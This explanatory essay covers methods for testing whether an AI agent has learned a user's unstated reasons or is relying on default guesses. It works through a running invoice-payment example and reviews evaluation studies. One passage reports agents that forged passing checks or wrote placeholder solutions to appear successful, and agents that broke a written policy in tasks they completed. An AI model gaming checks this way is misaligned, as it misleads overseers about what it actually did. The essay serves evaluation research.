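# How to tell whether an AI agent has learned a user's tacit knowledge or is acting on wrong assumptions

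## The problem: the right action for the wrong reason

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as sorting mail, writing code or paying bills. People who give an agent work leave most of what they know about it unsaid, as they would with a new colleague, and the agent fills the gaps. It may have learned what the user knows, or it may have made a plausible guess that happens to fit so far. The two look alike while the work stays the same, and the difference shows when the agent meets a case the user never mentioned.

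Suppose Mara owns a print shop and buys paper from Harlow Paper, whose invoices allow thirty days for payment and offer a small discount for paying early. She always pays within a week because Harlow is a two-person firm that cannot wait for its money. She has never told anyone this because nobody has asked. When she hands her bills to an agent, it goes through her past payments, assumes she wants the discount, and also pays Harlow within a week. Her past payments are consistent with both her reason and the agent's assumption.

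Then Harlow stops offering the early-payment discount. Mara would still pay within a week, but paying early no longer saves money, so her agent keeps the payment in the shop's account until day thirty. Harlow goes without the money for three more weeks. The agent is following the same rule as before, so this is not a malfunction.

Mara's reason is her *rationale*. A user's rationale is why they do something, and it determines what they would do in a new case. The agent has an *assumption* instead, something it treats as true of the user or the task although nobody told it so and it has no good evidence. This assumption is also a *default guess*, which is what a capable agent would do for any user it knew nothing about. The guess looks reasonable partly because most shops do want the discount.

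An action can be right or wrong, and so can the reason behind it, which gives four cases:

| | Right reason (Harlow cannot wait) | Wrong reason (Mara wants the discount) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right action** | The agent pays within a week, and will go on doing so on any terms. | The agent pays within a week, for as long as the discount lasts. |
| **Wrong action** | The agent means to pay quickly but sends the money to an account that Harlow has closed. | The discount has gone, and the agent pays on day thirty. |

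Mara will hear about both of the wrong actions, because Harlow will telephone. But her bank statement looks the same whether the agent pays on time for her reason or for its own. People usually catch a fault by noticing a bad result, and a payment that arrives on time gives Mara nothing to correct. A year of punctual payments even gives her grounds to check less often, so she may well have stopped looking by the time Harlow changes its terms. The two cases under "wrong reason" show the same unchanged agent before and after that change.

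Many evaluations record only whether the task succeeded, so it is hard to know how often agents do the right thing for a wrong reason. The most direct count is in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), which tested three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on math problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Other language models graded each written step as right, partly flawed or wrong. Depending on the model tested, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the pass mark. In Advani's example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gives the product as 12, which is the correct answer only because the two errors cancel.

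The percentage does not apply to Mara's agent. The models were small and already old when the study appeared in January 2026, and the grading was strict, with one wrong step in a four-step solution enough to fail. The tasks also didn't involve a user with her own reasons. But scoring only the answers would have missed every one of these cases, and that limitation does apply to her agent.

Studies of full agents have found the same blind spot. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites work by Levy and colleagues on web agents that managed code repositories and online purchases under a written policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) draws on the full records of long agent runs, some of which appeared to succeed because the agent had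 written a placeholder solution or forged a passing check. A careful reader of the log can catch a broken policy or a forged check, but Mara's agent is harder to catch because it broke no rule and faked nothing.

### What users know and do not say

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He begins *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) with skills, as examples of "things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may even have an entirely wrong idea of how she does it. Polanyi's explanation is that we know some things by attending to them and others only by relying on them while we attend to something else. Someone who recognizes a friend attends to the face and relies on features that she could not list. On this account, knowledge is tacit to the extent that we cannot tell the particulars we rely on.

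Polanyi also cites an experiment, close to Mara's problem, which shows that people, too, can respond correctly and give a false account of what they are responding to. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon learned to expect the shock after those syllables, but when the psychologists asked which syllables they were, the subjects picked out the wrong ones.

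Polanyi argues that we can teach skills we can't put into words, but that teaching always leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by her own intelligent effort. A teacher who points at examples hasn't defined what they are examples of, so a pupil who understands has discovered something the teacher couldn't tell her. Mara's past payments are examples in this sense. Her agent tried to work out what they were examples of and got it wrong.

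Mara's reason is nonetheless an odd fit for Polanyi's definition, because she could tell it in one sentence. The sociologist Harry Collins made room for such cases. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words if someone took the trouble.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what the body can do and its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
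- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and nobody can foresee how to spell it out.

Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, puts it. Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may simply not realize what the other person needs to know, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Mara's silence about Harlow is of this sort. For collective knowledge Collins uses the example of a master baker. Machines can take over a great deal of the baker's work, but they cannot take over the judgment of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, since that depends on what the people around the baker accept. The kinds mostly occur together, and to the person on the outside they feel the same: until someone speaks, the only way to get the knowledge is to spend time with the person who has it. (Collins would not say that a machine ever *has*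 such knowledge, but that is a separate dispute.)

Here, tacit knowledge means what a person knows and acts on but has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. This definition has to be wider than Polanyi's because most of the tacit knowledge an office or coding agent encounters seems to be relational, meaning that the person could state it but hasn't.

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, ran with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and solved 19.1% of tasks from specialized software projects on the first attempt. Giving it the source code of every component that a correct solution would need raised the rate to roughly 23%. Adding summaries of those components, which the agent wrote after exploring the project, helped very little more.

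In one of the failed tasks, the agent had to write a function that sets up a search-and-answer component. Its code ran without error but failed every test because it broke two of the project's unwritten conventions. First, the project wraps each user's query in a fixed template before converting it into numbers for matching, so the stored texts need the same template to match correctly. Second, the function should have registered its language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program look it up. If they don't find it, they use a default without reporting a problem. A colleague could have explained either convention in a sentence, but the agent never went looking for them, and Jiang and colleagues found no sign in its reasoning that it had noticed a gap. They treat it as a general property of tacit knowledge that an agent without it does not realize anything is missing.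 Tests exposed the mistake in this case, but Mara has no tests.

People who build such agents describe the same problem. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organizations between February and May 2026, then surveyed another 80. They found that the reasons behind a design often stayed in developers' heads. One interviewee said that colleagues share some of these reasons only in conversation, and that to learn why a piece of code looks the way it does, you have to ask the person who wrote it. This developer could read what the code did but, as in Mara's case, was missing the reason for it.

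Collective knowledge also comes up. Another interviewee said the difference between an exceptional senior developer and a strong graduate was largely taste, a sense of where to make a change and what sort of change would be good, but did not know how to define or measure it. An office agent needs similar judgment to decide how firmly to chase a late customer. Somatic knowledge, such as how Mara might tell by touch that a batch of paper is damp, hardly arises for an agent that works only with text and files.

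### What makes an assumption hidden

Requirements engineering, the part of software development that settles what a program has to do, offers a more exact way to describe the gap. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, start from a single written requirement, *R*. They write *W(R)* for everything that a competent software architect would need to take as true in order to implement *R* correctly, and *E(R)* for the part of it that *R* states. The hidden assumptions are what remains:

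*A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)*

The backslash means "minus" for sets. The definition fits any task one person hands to another if we replace the architect with a competent worker.

Suppose Mara's instruction is "Pay Harlow the way I do", which specifies whom to pay and makes her past practice the guide. To pay this month's invoice, a competent bookkeeper would also need to know that a week is the limit, but not Mara's reason for it. The bookkeeper would need the reason only if the instruction also covered invoices on terms that Mara has not yet seen. The size of *A(R)* therefore depends on how much the user has delegated, and it is far larger for a standing instruction than for a single errand.

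Singh and colleagues distinguish hidden assumptions from ambiguity and vagueness. An *ambiguous* instruction includes the point but allows conflicting readings. For example, "pay Harlow by Friday" could mean that the money must leave by Friday or arrive by Friday. A *vague* instruction includes the point but is too loose, as in "pay Harlow promptly". A hidden assumption is missing from the instruction altogether, which makes it harder to spot. A reader can stop at "promptly" and ask what it means, but no word in the instruction marks the place where Mara's reason is missing. The assumptions a competent worker needs to make also vary by trade, so they can't be found with a general checklist.

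This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and *HiddenLens* itself does not always keep to it. One of its standard examples is the word "quickly", which supposedly hides a limit of 200 milliseconds, but "quickly" is a vague word by the paper's own definition. The software that Singh and colleagues built also relies on unclear wording. It first searches a requirement for unclear terms, and if it finds none, it returns the requirement unchanged. Its reported accuracy (an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect) therefore applies to assumptions that depend on an unclear word. The software would probably return "Pay Harlow within seven days" unchanged, because every word in it is clear.

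What the agent takes as true may differ from what it needs to take as true, which is what *A(R)* holds. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. It tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple request left out a constraint, such as one about privacy or irreversible loss, that the agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of them in February 2026, though that figure is probably out of date because today's models are stronger. The scenarios were also easier than Mara's case, because her reason isn't in her files for the agent to find.

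### How an agent comes to know a user

A language model does not retain information from one working session to the next by itself. Information about a particular user has to reach the agent as text, which can happen in several ways.

The plainest is an instruction file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, users of its coding agent Claude Code can keep a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of every session. Such files are now common in software projects, and they often describe the program's architecture, or how its parts fit together. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a count of 2,303 such files, 68.1% of which covered architecture. The files can become outdated when the code changes and nobody updates them.

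The agent can also write its own notes. Claude Code keeps a second store for what it learns from the user's corrections and preferences, and the model decides what to save. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature in the coding agent Codex, off by default, that turns earlier conversations into files of preferences, routines and project conventions. OpenAI's *Chronicle* covers an optional addition that draws on the user's recent screen activity, so the agent can learn from work the user never described to it. ChatGPT gathers similar information about a user's preferences, projects and constraints from past chats, using a system that OpenAI announced in *Dreaming* in June 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, although OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out.

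Agents can also ask questions. In one setup mode, Claude Code explores a project and asks the user about whatever it could not work out. Some teams that Lyu and colleagues interviewed had their agents pause when knowledge was missing, so that a developer could find the person who had it.

Nearly all of these methods could miss Mara's reason. If she writes "pay Harlow within a week" in the instruction file, the agent gets the action without the reason. It will then pay on time after the discount ends, but it still won't know what to do when Harlow asks for a deposit or when another two-person supplier comes along. Her past payments, used as examples, fit both reasons. A record of her screen would show her paying the invoice but not why.

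Corrections fail Mara in a different way, because they come only after mistakes. Anthropic advises users to add to the instruction file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when they find themselves retyping a correction from last session. This is sensible advice, but Mara's agent has made no mistake so far, so nothing prompts her to write anything down. The agent may save a note that she likes early-payment discounts, and later sessions will load that guess alongside the things she did say. The agent could have learned the truth in a minute by asking her, but it would first have had to doubt its guess.

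There are four main views on how Mara could find out which kind of agent she has. The first is that well-chosen test cases are enough. She could show the agent an invoice from Harlow without the discount and see when it pays. The second is that the agent should explain what it has learned, so that Mara can read the line about discounts and strike it out. The third is that Mara should look at whether the agent asks questions, because a good agent would have checked with her when Harlow's terms changed. The fourth is that behavior and explanations can both mislead, so somebody has to look inside the model for what produced the payment.

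## The view that well-chosen test cases are enough

Mara needs Harlow to get its money on time, whether or not her agent shares her thoughts about Harlow. On this view, an agent has learned what she knows if it does what she would do, including in new cases. The test is to give it new cases and watch what it does.

There are good reasons for this view. Test cases check an agent's actions, which are what affect users, and a tester can score many of them without interpretation, for example by checking whether a payment left the account by day seven. Testing by action also suits knowledge that people cannot put into words, which is why a master baker judges an apprentice by the loaves. In the shock experiment that Polanyi cites, anyone who had only interviewed the subjects would have wrongly concluded that they had learned nothing.

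The obvious objection is that an agent can pass a test by a lucky guess. Defenders of testing reply that this is the fault of badly chosen cases. A single invoice without the discount would have exposed Mara's agent. The tester therefore has to choose cases carefully and find out how often an agent that was only guessing would pass them.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that an agent with the user's knowledge acts correctly 95% of the time, and that an agent making default guesses happens to be right 70% of the time. (Both figures are invented for the example.) A pass is then 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, times as likely from the agent that knows. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio. For a run of passes the ratios multiply, so ten in a row give

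(0.95 / 0.70)^10 ≈ 21

or odds of about 21 to 1 in favor of knowledge. If the guesser is right only 20% of the time, two passes do slightly better:

(0.95 / 0.20)^2 ≈ 23

| How often a guesser passes | One pass favors knowledge by | Passes in a row needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 to 1 | 56 |
| 70% | 1.36 to 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 4.75 to 1 | 2 |

An agent that is guessing does worst where the user's wishes differ from most people's, so those cases are the most useful tests. An invoice that Mara would handle like every other shop owner belongs near the top of the table, and she could watch the agent process dozens of them and learn very little.

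How confident Mara should be depends on both these ratios and her initial belief. If she initially thought that nine agents in ten would only be guessing, a ratio of 21 to 1 should leave her about 70% confident that hers is not. Even one failure weakens the evidence considerably. If the agent passes nine cases and fails one, the 21 to 1 ratio against the 70% guesser drops below 3 to 1.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that once we know which kind of agent we have, the result of one case doesn't help us predict the next. Ten Harlow invoices with the same discount are not independent, because a guess that fits one fits them all. The ten passes then count as one, and the odds are 1.36 to 1. Mara would do better with cases that require different handling, such as an invoice without the discount, a request for a deposit and a first bill from another two-person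 supplier.

An agent that pays every supplier at once would pass even the test with no discount on the invoice. Suppose Mara also buys from a large mill, which she pays on day thirty when it offers no discount. She can give the agent an invoice from each supplier, with the same amount and terms, and pass it only if it pays Harlow early and the mill on day thirty. This is a *matched pair*, two cases that are alike except for one fact and call for different actions. An agent that treats both suppliers the same way fails, and one that tosses a coin for each invoice passes a quarter of the time. The differing fact can be almost anything, including whether the user accepted or ignored an earlier proposal.

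The calculation compares only two agents, one that knows and one that guesses at a stated rate. A third agent might act for some other wrong reason that fits every case so far, and it is harder to tell whether actions could ever rule out all such reasons.

### Measuring the guess

Testers can measure the guesser's pass rate, rather than assume it, by running the same tasks on an agent that has no information about the user.

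In *AdaptArena*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that use websites had learned a user's preferences. They had a language model act as ten different users, each with twelve preferences, and recorded what it did. One user, for example, preferred to drive and looked up travel times by car. They then gave other agents 480 new tasks that didn't mention the preferences, such as finding how long it takes to get from one place to another. An answer counted as correct only if it fitted the user's preference.

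With no information about the user, the six models tested in September 2026 succeeded in 7% to 9% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did best with access to the recorded history, succeeding in 75 tasks (15.6%), compared with 37 without it. So up to half of its successes could have been guesses. Two people who looked at a sample of the recordings identified the preference about 86% of the time, so the recordings usually contained enough information to identify it.

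Shin and colleagues also found that when they told Gemini 3 Pro exactly which preference mattered, it succeeded in 82.9% of the tasks, below the 95% assumed above. It failed the rest because it used the websites badly. A failed task is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it would be at 95%, and a tester needs this second measurement to interpret failures. With both measured rates in the calculation, an agent that has the preference is about 11 times as likely to pass a task as one that is guessing.

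Other tests contain few informative cases. In October 2026, *PersonaCUABench* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's results on computer tasks with and without a written profile of the user. Among the tasks that required an action, the profile changed the outcome in only 10 of 144 combinations of user and task. The instructions for those tasks were already complete, so the small difference is not a fault in the agent, but its successes there don't show that it knew its users.

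### Withholding the knowledge

A *withheld-knowledge control* reruns the task without giving the agent the user's knowledge. It measures the guess rate and shows whether success depends on the knowledge at all. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (Tian, Li and colleagues, August 2026) presents a set of tasks built around this control.

They started with fifteen office and technical tasks, such as adding up the cost of a product from its parts list, auditing airline bookings and scoring the risk in contract clauses. Each task came with a private document of a few kilobytes. Most of these contained conventions that an outsider could not work out, such as an in-house threshold or a baseline of 235 where others might use 240. Without the document, a capable agent can give a reasonable answer but can't tell whether it is the correct one.

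The agent received the same instruction, byte for byte, whether or not it had the document. The instruction mentioned only "the established in-house specification" and told the agent to use common conventions if it found none. This fallback required the agent to commit to a guess. The control would be much weaker without it, because an agent that noticed something missing might stop and report a problem, and the tester would learn nothing about what it would have guessed.

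The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, attempted each task five times with the document and five times without it. It passed 51 of 75 attempts (68%) with the document and none of 75 without it. A program checked every answer against an exact solution, so no language model had to judge the answers.

The fifteen tasks are enough to show that this agent needed the documents for these tasks. With the document, it passed at least once on twelve of the fifteen, and without it on none. A single task shows much less. By the 95% intervals that Tian and colleagues report, an agent that fails all five attempts at a task could still have a guess rate as high as 43%. Zero passes in 75 attempts would lower that limit to about 5% if all the attempts were independent, but repeated attempts at the same task may not be, so it is safer to count tasks.

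The study does not show how often real work is like this. Tian and colleagues planted the conventions so that nobody could guess them, and the zero mainly confirms that they succeeded. The agent also did not have to learn anything from a person, because somebody had already written the knowledge down and given it to the agent. The study validates a way of building tests, but it is much weaker evidence about whether agents pick up what users leave unsaid.

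A smaller experiment in the same study tested a second agent, Qwen3.6-Plus running in a program called OpenCode, which passed only 17 of 75 attempts with the documents. Tian and colleagues then took two tasks it had failed every time and pasted the document and data for each into a conversation, using a shortened set of data in one case. Qwen stated the private conventions correctly and reached the right answer in all 20 tries. It could evidently use the knowledge, so it had probably failed earlier because of trouble finding files, using tools or formatting the output. The original score did not show whether the cause was this kind of trouble or ignorance of the conventions.

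The other experiment shortened one document to a quarter of its length by removing the explanations and worked examples and keeping only the rules. Claude still passed five times out of five. It did not need the explanations to pass, so the test could not have shown whether it understood them. In Mara's case, an agent could likewise pass with an instruction file that says only to pay Harlow within a week, and passing would not show whether it understood the reason for that rule.

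### Supplying the wrong knowledge

An agent might do better with a document for reasons that have little to do with its contents. Any document on the subject could lead the agent to work more carefully or show it the expected format. A third condition, in which the agent receives a document that looks right but is wrong, controls for this.

Tian and colleagues tried this on the parts-list task. They changed three conventions in the document and left the rest nearly the same. They raised the overhead rate from 12% to 15% and altered the rules for handling a missing price and a part that contains itself. Claude passed all five attempts with the correct document and none of the five with the altered one, so the document's contents mattered on this task. They point out that they tested only one task and one model. The pass rate also doesn't show whether Claude followed the altered rules or went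 wrong in some other way. A tester could find out by working out the answer implied by the altered document and checking whether the agent gave it.

The usual wrong-knowledge control for knowledge about a person is to swap in somebody else's history. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, November 2026) showed how misleading this can be. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, sorted news articles into 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from a user's history. Its accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random other user's. That gap of about 10 points could easily be mistaken for the effect of something personal the model had learned.

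Most of that gap came from the subject matter. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the articles with their six category labels, the difference between the right user and a random one was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the original gap. The model lost only 3.6 points when given a similar user's history, and 0.9 points when given an artificial history assembled from other people's articles but matched on category and wording.

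The same study found a problem with the withheld-knowledge control. Hiding the history from a model that had trained with it lowered its score by 4.8 points. But a model trained from the start to work without a history scored only 2.3 points lower than the one that had it. The larger drop partly reflects the disruption of removing an input the model relies on. Emptying an agent's memory file may cause the same disruption, so a fairer comparison is with an agent set up to work without one.

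The percentages from sorting news with a small model will not carry over to paying bills, but the warning about the control still applies. If Mara tested her agent by giving it a restaurant's payment records, it would probably do badly, and she would learn only that restaurants and print shops buy different supplies. She should borrow the records of another print shop, preferably one with a small supplier and an owner who does want the discount.

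A language model used as a grader should be checked in the same way. *UXBench Pro* (2026) had a model compare responses written with and without the user's profile. The grader preferred the response written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it could not see the profile, and in 54.8% when it could. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that drop. *UXBench Pro* takes this as evidence that the match between profile and user caused the drop, which seems right for the larger part, but the other 43% remained even with the scrambled profile.

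### Leaks, retries and new cases

A withheld-knowledge control fails if the agent can get the knowledge another way. The private value may appear in a file name or an example, or the agent may find last month's solution in a folder. Tian and colleagues wrote programs that search the instructions and data for the planted values, but only for nine of the fifteen tasks, and such a search can miss a paraphrase. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, is designed to keep the user's written profile from the agent, which would otherwise have nothing to infer. Only the language model that plays the user has the profile, while the agent sees a log of what the user did, when and where.

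The model's training is another possible leak, since an agent may have learned a supposedly private fact from the internet. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tacit-FLE, a test of know-how hidden in maintenance records, set in the factory-building game Factorio. Because models' training data includes text about the game, the test replaces the names of its items and machines with arbitrary labels.

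In each of the 104 trials, run in October 2026, an agent managed a simulated factory with one hidden fault. It had 30 to 75 turns in which it could inspect machines, wait, replace a part or refill a store. It might also have old maintenance logs, which recorded individual incidents but not the principle behind them. One log might record that machine B stopped after A failed, and another that C stopped after B failed. An experienced engineer would know to look at A when C stops, even though this isn't written in any log. None of the logs described a repair of the fault under test, so the agent could not copy an earlier fix.

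Lee and colleagues used three kinds of task. *Chain* tasks require the agent to link incidents in this way. In *conjunction* tasks it has to combine an old repair with a production plan and a current reading, and in *elimination* tasks it rules out the known faults to find one that the logs never mention. They compared their own system, OntoAct, with several others, all using the model GPT-5.6 Luna. One of the others, ReAct, is a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and it ran both without the logs and with up to five retrieved records. Adding up their results for small, medium and large factories gives these repair rates:

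| Type of task | ReAct, no logs | ReAct, some logs | OntoAct, logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (44 trials) | 11% | 20% | 70% |
| Conjunction (32 trials) | 69% | 59% | 100% |
| Elimination (28 trials) | 75% | 64% | 89% |
| All (104 trials) | 46% | 44% | 85% |

An agent with no access to the know-how repaired nearly half the factories. It did so well on elimination tasks that OntoAct's successes there are almost no evidence of whether OntoAct used the logs. On chain tasks, OntoAct was about six times as likely to make the repair as the agent without the logs, but OntoAct also checks its hypotheses and actions against explicit rules, which could help by itself. The two ReAct columns are the proper control because only the logs differ between them. There the logs made no overall difference, so an agent can evidently have the logs without extracting the know-how from them.

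ReAct managed so many repairs without the logs because the test lets an agent keep trying after a wrong repair, which just uses up a turn. In the large factories, only 3.5% of ReAct's replacements addressed the real fault, yet it eventually fixed 45% of the factories. It made sixteen mistaken repairs per large factory, while OntoAct made fewer than two. Mara's agent would not get second chances with Harlow's money, so a test for it should score the first attempt, or at least penalize wrong ones.

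New cases matter as much as clean ones, because an agent that has seen the answer may only be remembering it. Romanova and colleagues found that a user's own history outperformed a similar user's by 3.2 points for people whose data the model had trained on. For people whose data it had not trained on, the advantage was 0.65 points (interval −1.1 to 2.2), so there may have been none. In Mara's case, the Harlow invoice without the discount is a good test partly because nothing like it has happened before.

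A new case is fair, however, only if the agent could have worked out the answer from the information it had. Some details are *ask-only*, meaning that no record settles them. A wrong action on one of these mainly shows that the agent failed to ask. More history does not solve this problem. In *iPrefBench* (2026), it helped phone agents infer preferences but did not help them recognize what was still unresolved.

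### Agreement with one person or with everyone

Some tests of tacit knowledge measure how closely an agent's judgments match a person's, without setting any task. *TUX* (Li, Min and colleagues, May 2026) does this with a version of the party game *Wavelength*, in which players place an idea on a line between two opposites. For example, they might place "beach" between "calm" and "crowded", or a coworker who takes credit for your idea between confronting them and letting it go.

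In the study, 241 people and 200 agents with invented life stories placed the same ideas on the same lines. The score for a person and an agent is 1 minus the average distance between their placements, on a line of length 1. Li and colleagues matched each person with the agent closest in personality and compared that pair's score with the person's average score across all the agents. The matched pairs scored 0.667, compared with 0.651 across all the agents.

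A score of 0.667 is not by itself evidence of understanding, because two players who placed every idea at random, with all points on the line equally likely, would also average 0.667. (The average distance between two random points on a line is a third of its length.) Real players do not choose that way, so random pairing is the better baseline, and its score is only 0.016 lower. That difference is statistically reliable but small. It comes from Qwen3-14B, which Li and colleagues chose as their main model partly because it showed the largest gap of the four they tried.

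These agents also hadn't learned about the people they were matched with. Li and colleagues created the agents separately and paired them afterward, so the experiment shows that similar personalities go with slightly more similar judgments. In a side result that bears on testing, people who were more confident in their placements agreed less with the agents, apparently because they gave more extreme or unusual answers. The agents came closest to people whose answers were ordinary, as one would expect if the agents were making default guesses.

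Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's *Implicit Intelligence* scenarios test whether an agent has good defaults. Two independent experts reviewed each scenario to make sure that its hidden requirement was a shared expectation and not a quirk of the author. This suits a test of common sense, but it removes the cases that would reveal knowledge of one user. Some scenarios do include facts about the person, such as poor eyesight, but the correct response is still what any considerate stranger would choose, so an agent could pass all 205 scenarios and still be wrong about a particular user such as Harlow.

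GPT-5.2-pro's top score also depends on how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the score doesn't estimate how often agents miss the obvious in everyday work.

In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's wireless earbuds so they can listen to a podcast together. The phone's sound balance is set far to the right. To pass, the agent has to center the balance and switch to mono so that each earbud carries the full sound. Most people would want that. But if this user had moved the balance because of poor hearing in one ear, an assistant who knew this might leave it alone and so fail the test.

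## The view that the agent should explain what it learned

A test case exposes a wrong assumption only if somebody thinks of the right case, and Mara has no reason to try an invoice without a discount unless she already suspects that the discount matters. It would be easier to ask the agent what it learned. If it told her that it pays Harlow within a week to get the early-payment discount, she would spot the mistake at once. On this view, an agent has learned what a user knows when it can state that knowledge and the reason for it, and the user confirms both.

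Mara could then correct the assumption before Harlow was paid late, rather than finding out about it afterward.

Knowing the reason would also help the agent recognize when a rule no longer applies. Suppose a large paper company buys Harlow. The new owner can easily wait thirty days, so Mara would stop paying early. An agent that knew only the rule "pay Harlow within a week" would keep paying early, while one that knew her reason could work out that early payment was no longer needed.

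### A rule without its reason

The classic case is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. It applied if-then rules from doctors, such as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words in this rule meant but couldn't understand why it was correct.

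Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of an article from 1983, fills in the missing steps:

1. Tetracycline settles in a child's growing bones.
2. It permanently discolors the teeth.
3. Discolored teeth are an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should avoid the drug.

MYCIN contained none of these steps. It didn't need them in ordinary cases, because they are the same for every child. But when the infection might kill the child, a doctor who knows that the rule is about teeth can decide that stained teeth are the lesser harm and prescribe tetracycline anyway. As Clancey puts it, "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand the assumptions underlying it." MYCIN could not tell when such an exception was justified, because nothing in the program connected the rule with teeth.

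When MYCIN prompted for a piece of information, the user could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, and type WHY again to see the next rule in the chain. These answers accurately showed which rules the program was using, but not why the rules were right. Mara could run into the same problem. If she asked her agent why it had paid Harlow on day six, it might truthfully reply that it was following a note to pay within a week.

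Clancey's other example is an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the disease by traveling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time freak winds had carried the organisms to them. Someone who knows how the infection spreads can make sense of this, but MYCIN could not have diagnosed it with its rules.

An explanation can always be taken further. Clancey points out that a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon get into chemical bonding. But people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as a child not wanting black teeth. For Mara, "Harlow is a two-person firm that cannot wait for its money" would be enough.

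A false explanation can be as satisfying as a true one. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited that explanation, but it still leads students to the right rule. By 1993, Clancey had stopped thinking of justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct, because people can invent any number of them for or against a rule. MYCIN had also performed well without justifications. Reasons therefore matter most in unusual cases, and somebody has to check that the stated reason is the right one.

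### Saying it back

Doctors often overestimate how much their patients have understood. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly. The teach-back method is designed to close this gap. The patient explains in her own words what she has just heard, the doctor corrects any mistakes, and the patient tries again until she gets it right. If the lesson is a practical skill, she demonstrates it instead.

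Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and found that teach-back helped in 19 of them, although they rated only four as high quality. One study followed 42 people with asthma or chronic lung disease who were learning to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86% used it correctly, and after a second round they all did.

Randomized trials give more reason for caution. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026) reviewed nine in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*. In one trial, 30.4% of parents in the teach-back group made a mistake when measuring their child's medicine at home, compared with 54.2% of those who received standard counseling. This is encouraging because the trial measured what parents did, not just what they could repeat. But the teach-back group also received picture instructions and a dosing demonstration, so it is unclear how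 much of the improvement came from teach-back. Another trial came closer to isolating the effect of teach-back by adding it to a visual guide on how much toothpaste to use, and found no significant extra benefit.

In teach-back, a doctor can compare the patient's explanation with the lesson the doctor just gave, but Mara never gave her agent a lesson, so it would be explaining what it had worked out from her records. She could probably still recognize a wrong reason, even if she had never thought to state the right one. Fluent repetition is also weaker evidence of understanding from a language model than from a patient, because language models paraphrase well. If Mara's instruction file says to pay Harlow within a week, she would learn almost nothing from the agent's restatement of that line.

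### Marking what the agent added

The agent can also write out a plan before it acts. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, argue that this matters because it is hard to tell, once the code exists, which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent. A written specification is the one thing a developer can review before there is any code. It helps most if it keeps the two sources apart, as in this plan for Mara:

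| What the agent plans to do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Pay Harlow's invoices | Mara's instruction |
| Pay within seven days | Mara's past payments |
| Wait until day thirty if there is no discount | The agent's own assumption |

Mara only needs to read the last line closely. Without the second column, it would look as settled as the others.

A plan that listed everything the agent took for granted would be endless, so it needs a rule for what to include. *AssumptionMiner* (2026), a system for finding the assumptions in code written by language models, counts something as an implicit assumption if the user's prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but produce different behavior in at least one case. The choice of method for scrambling stored passwords is an example. Mara's discount also qualifies, because an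 invoice without one would be treated differently. (These are assumptions the agent did make, while Singh and colleagues define hidden assumptions as those a worker *needs* to make.) *AssumptionMiner* lists each assumption with its alternatives, which would show Mara that paying early regardless of the discount was an option.

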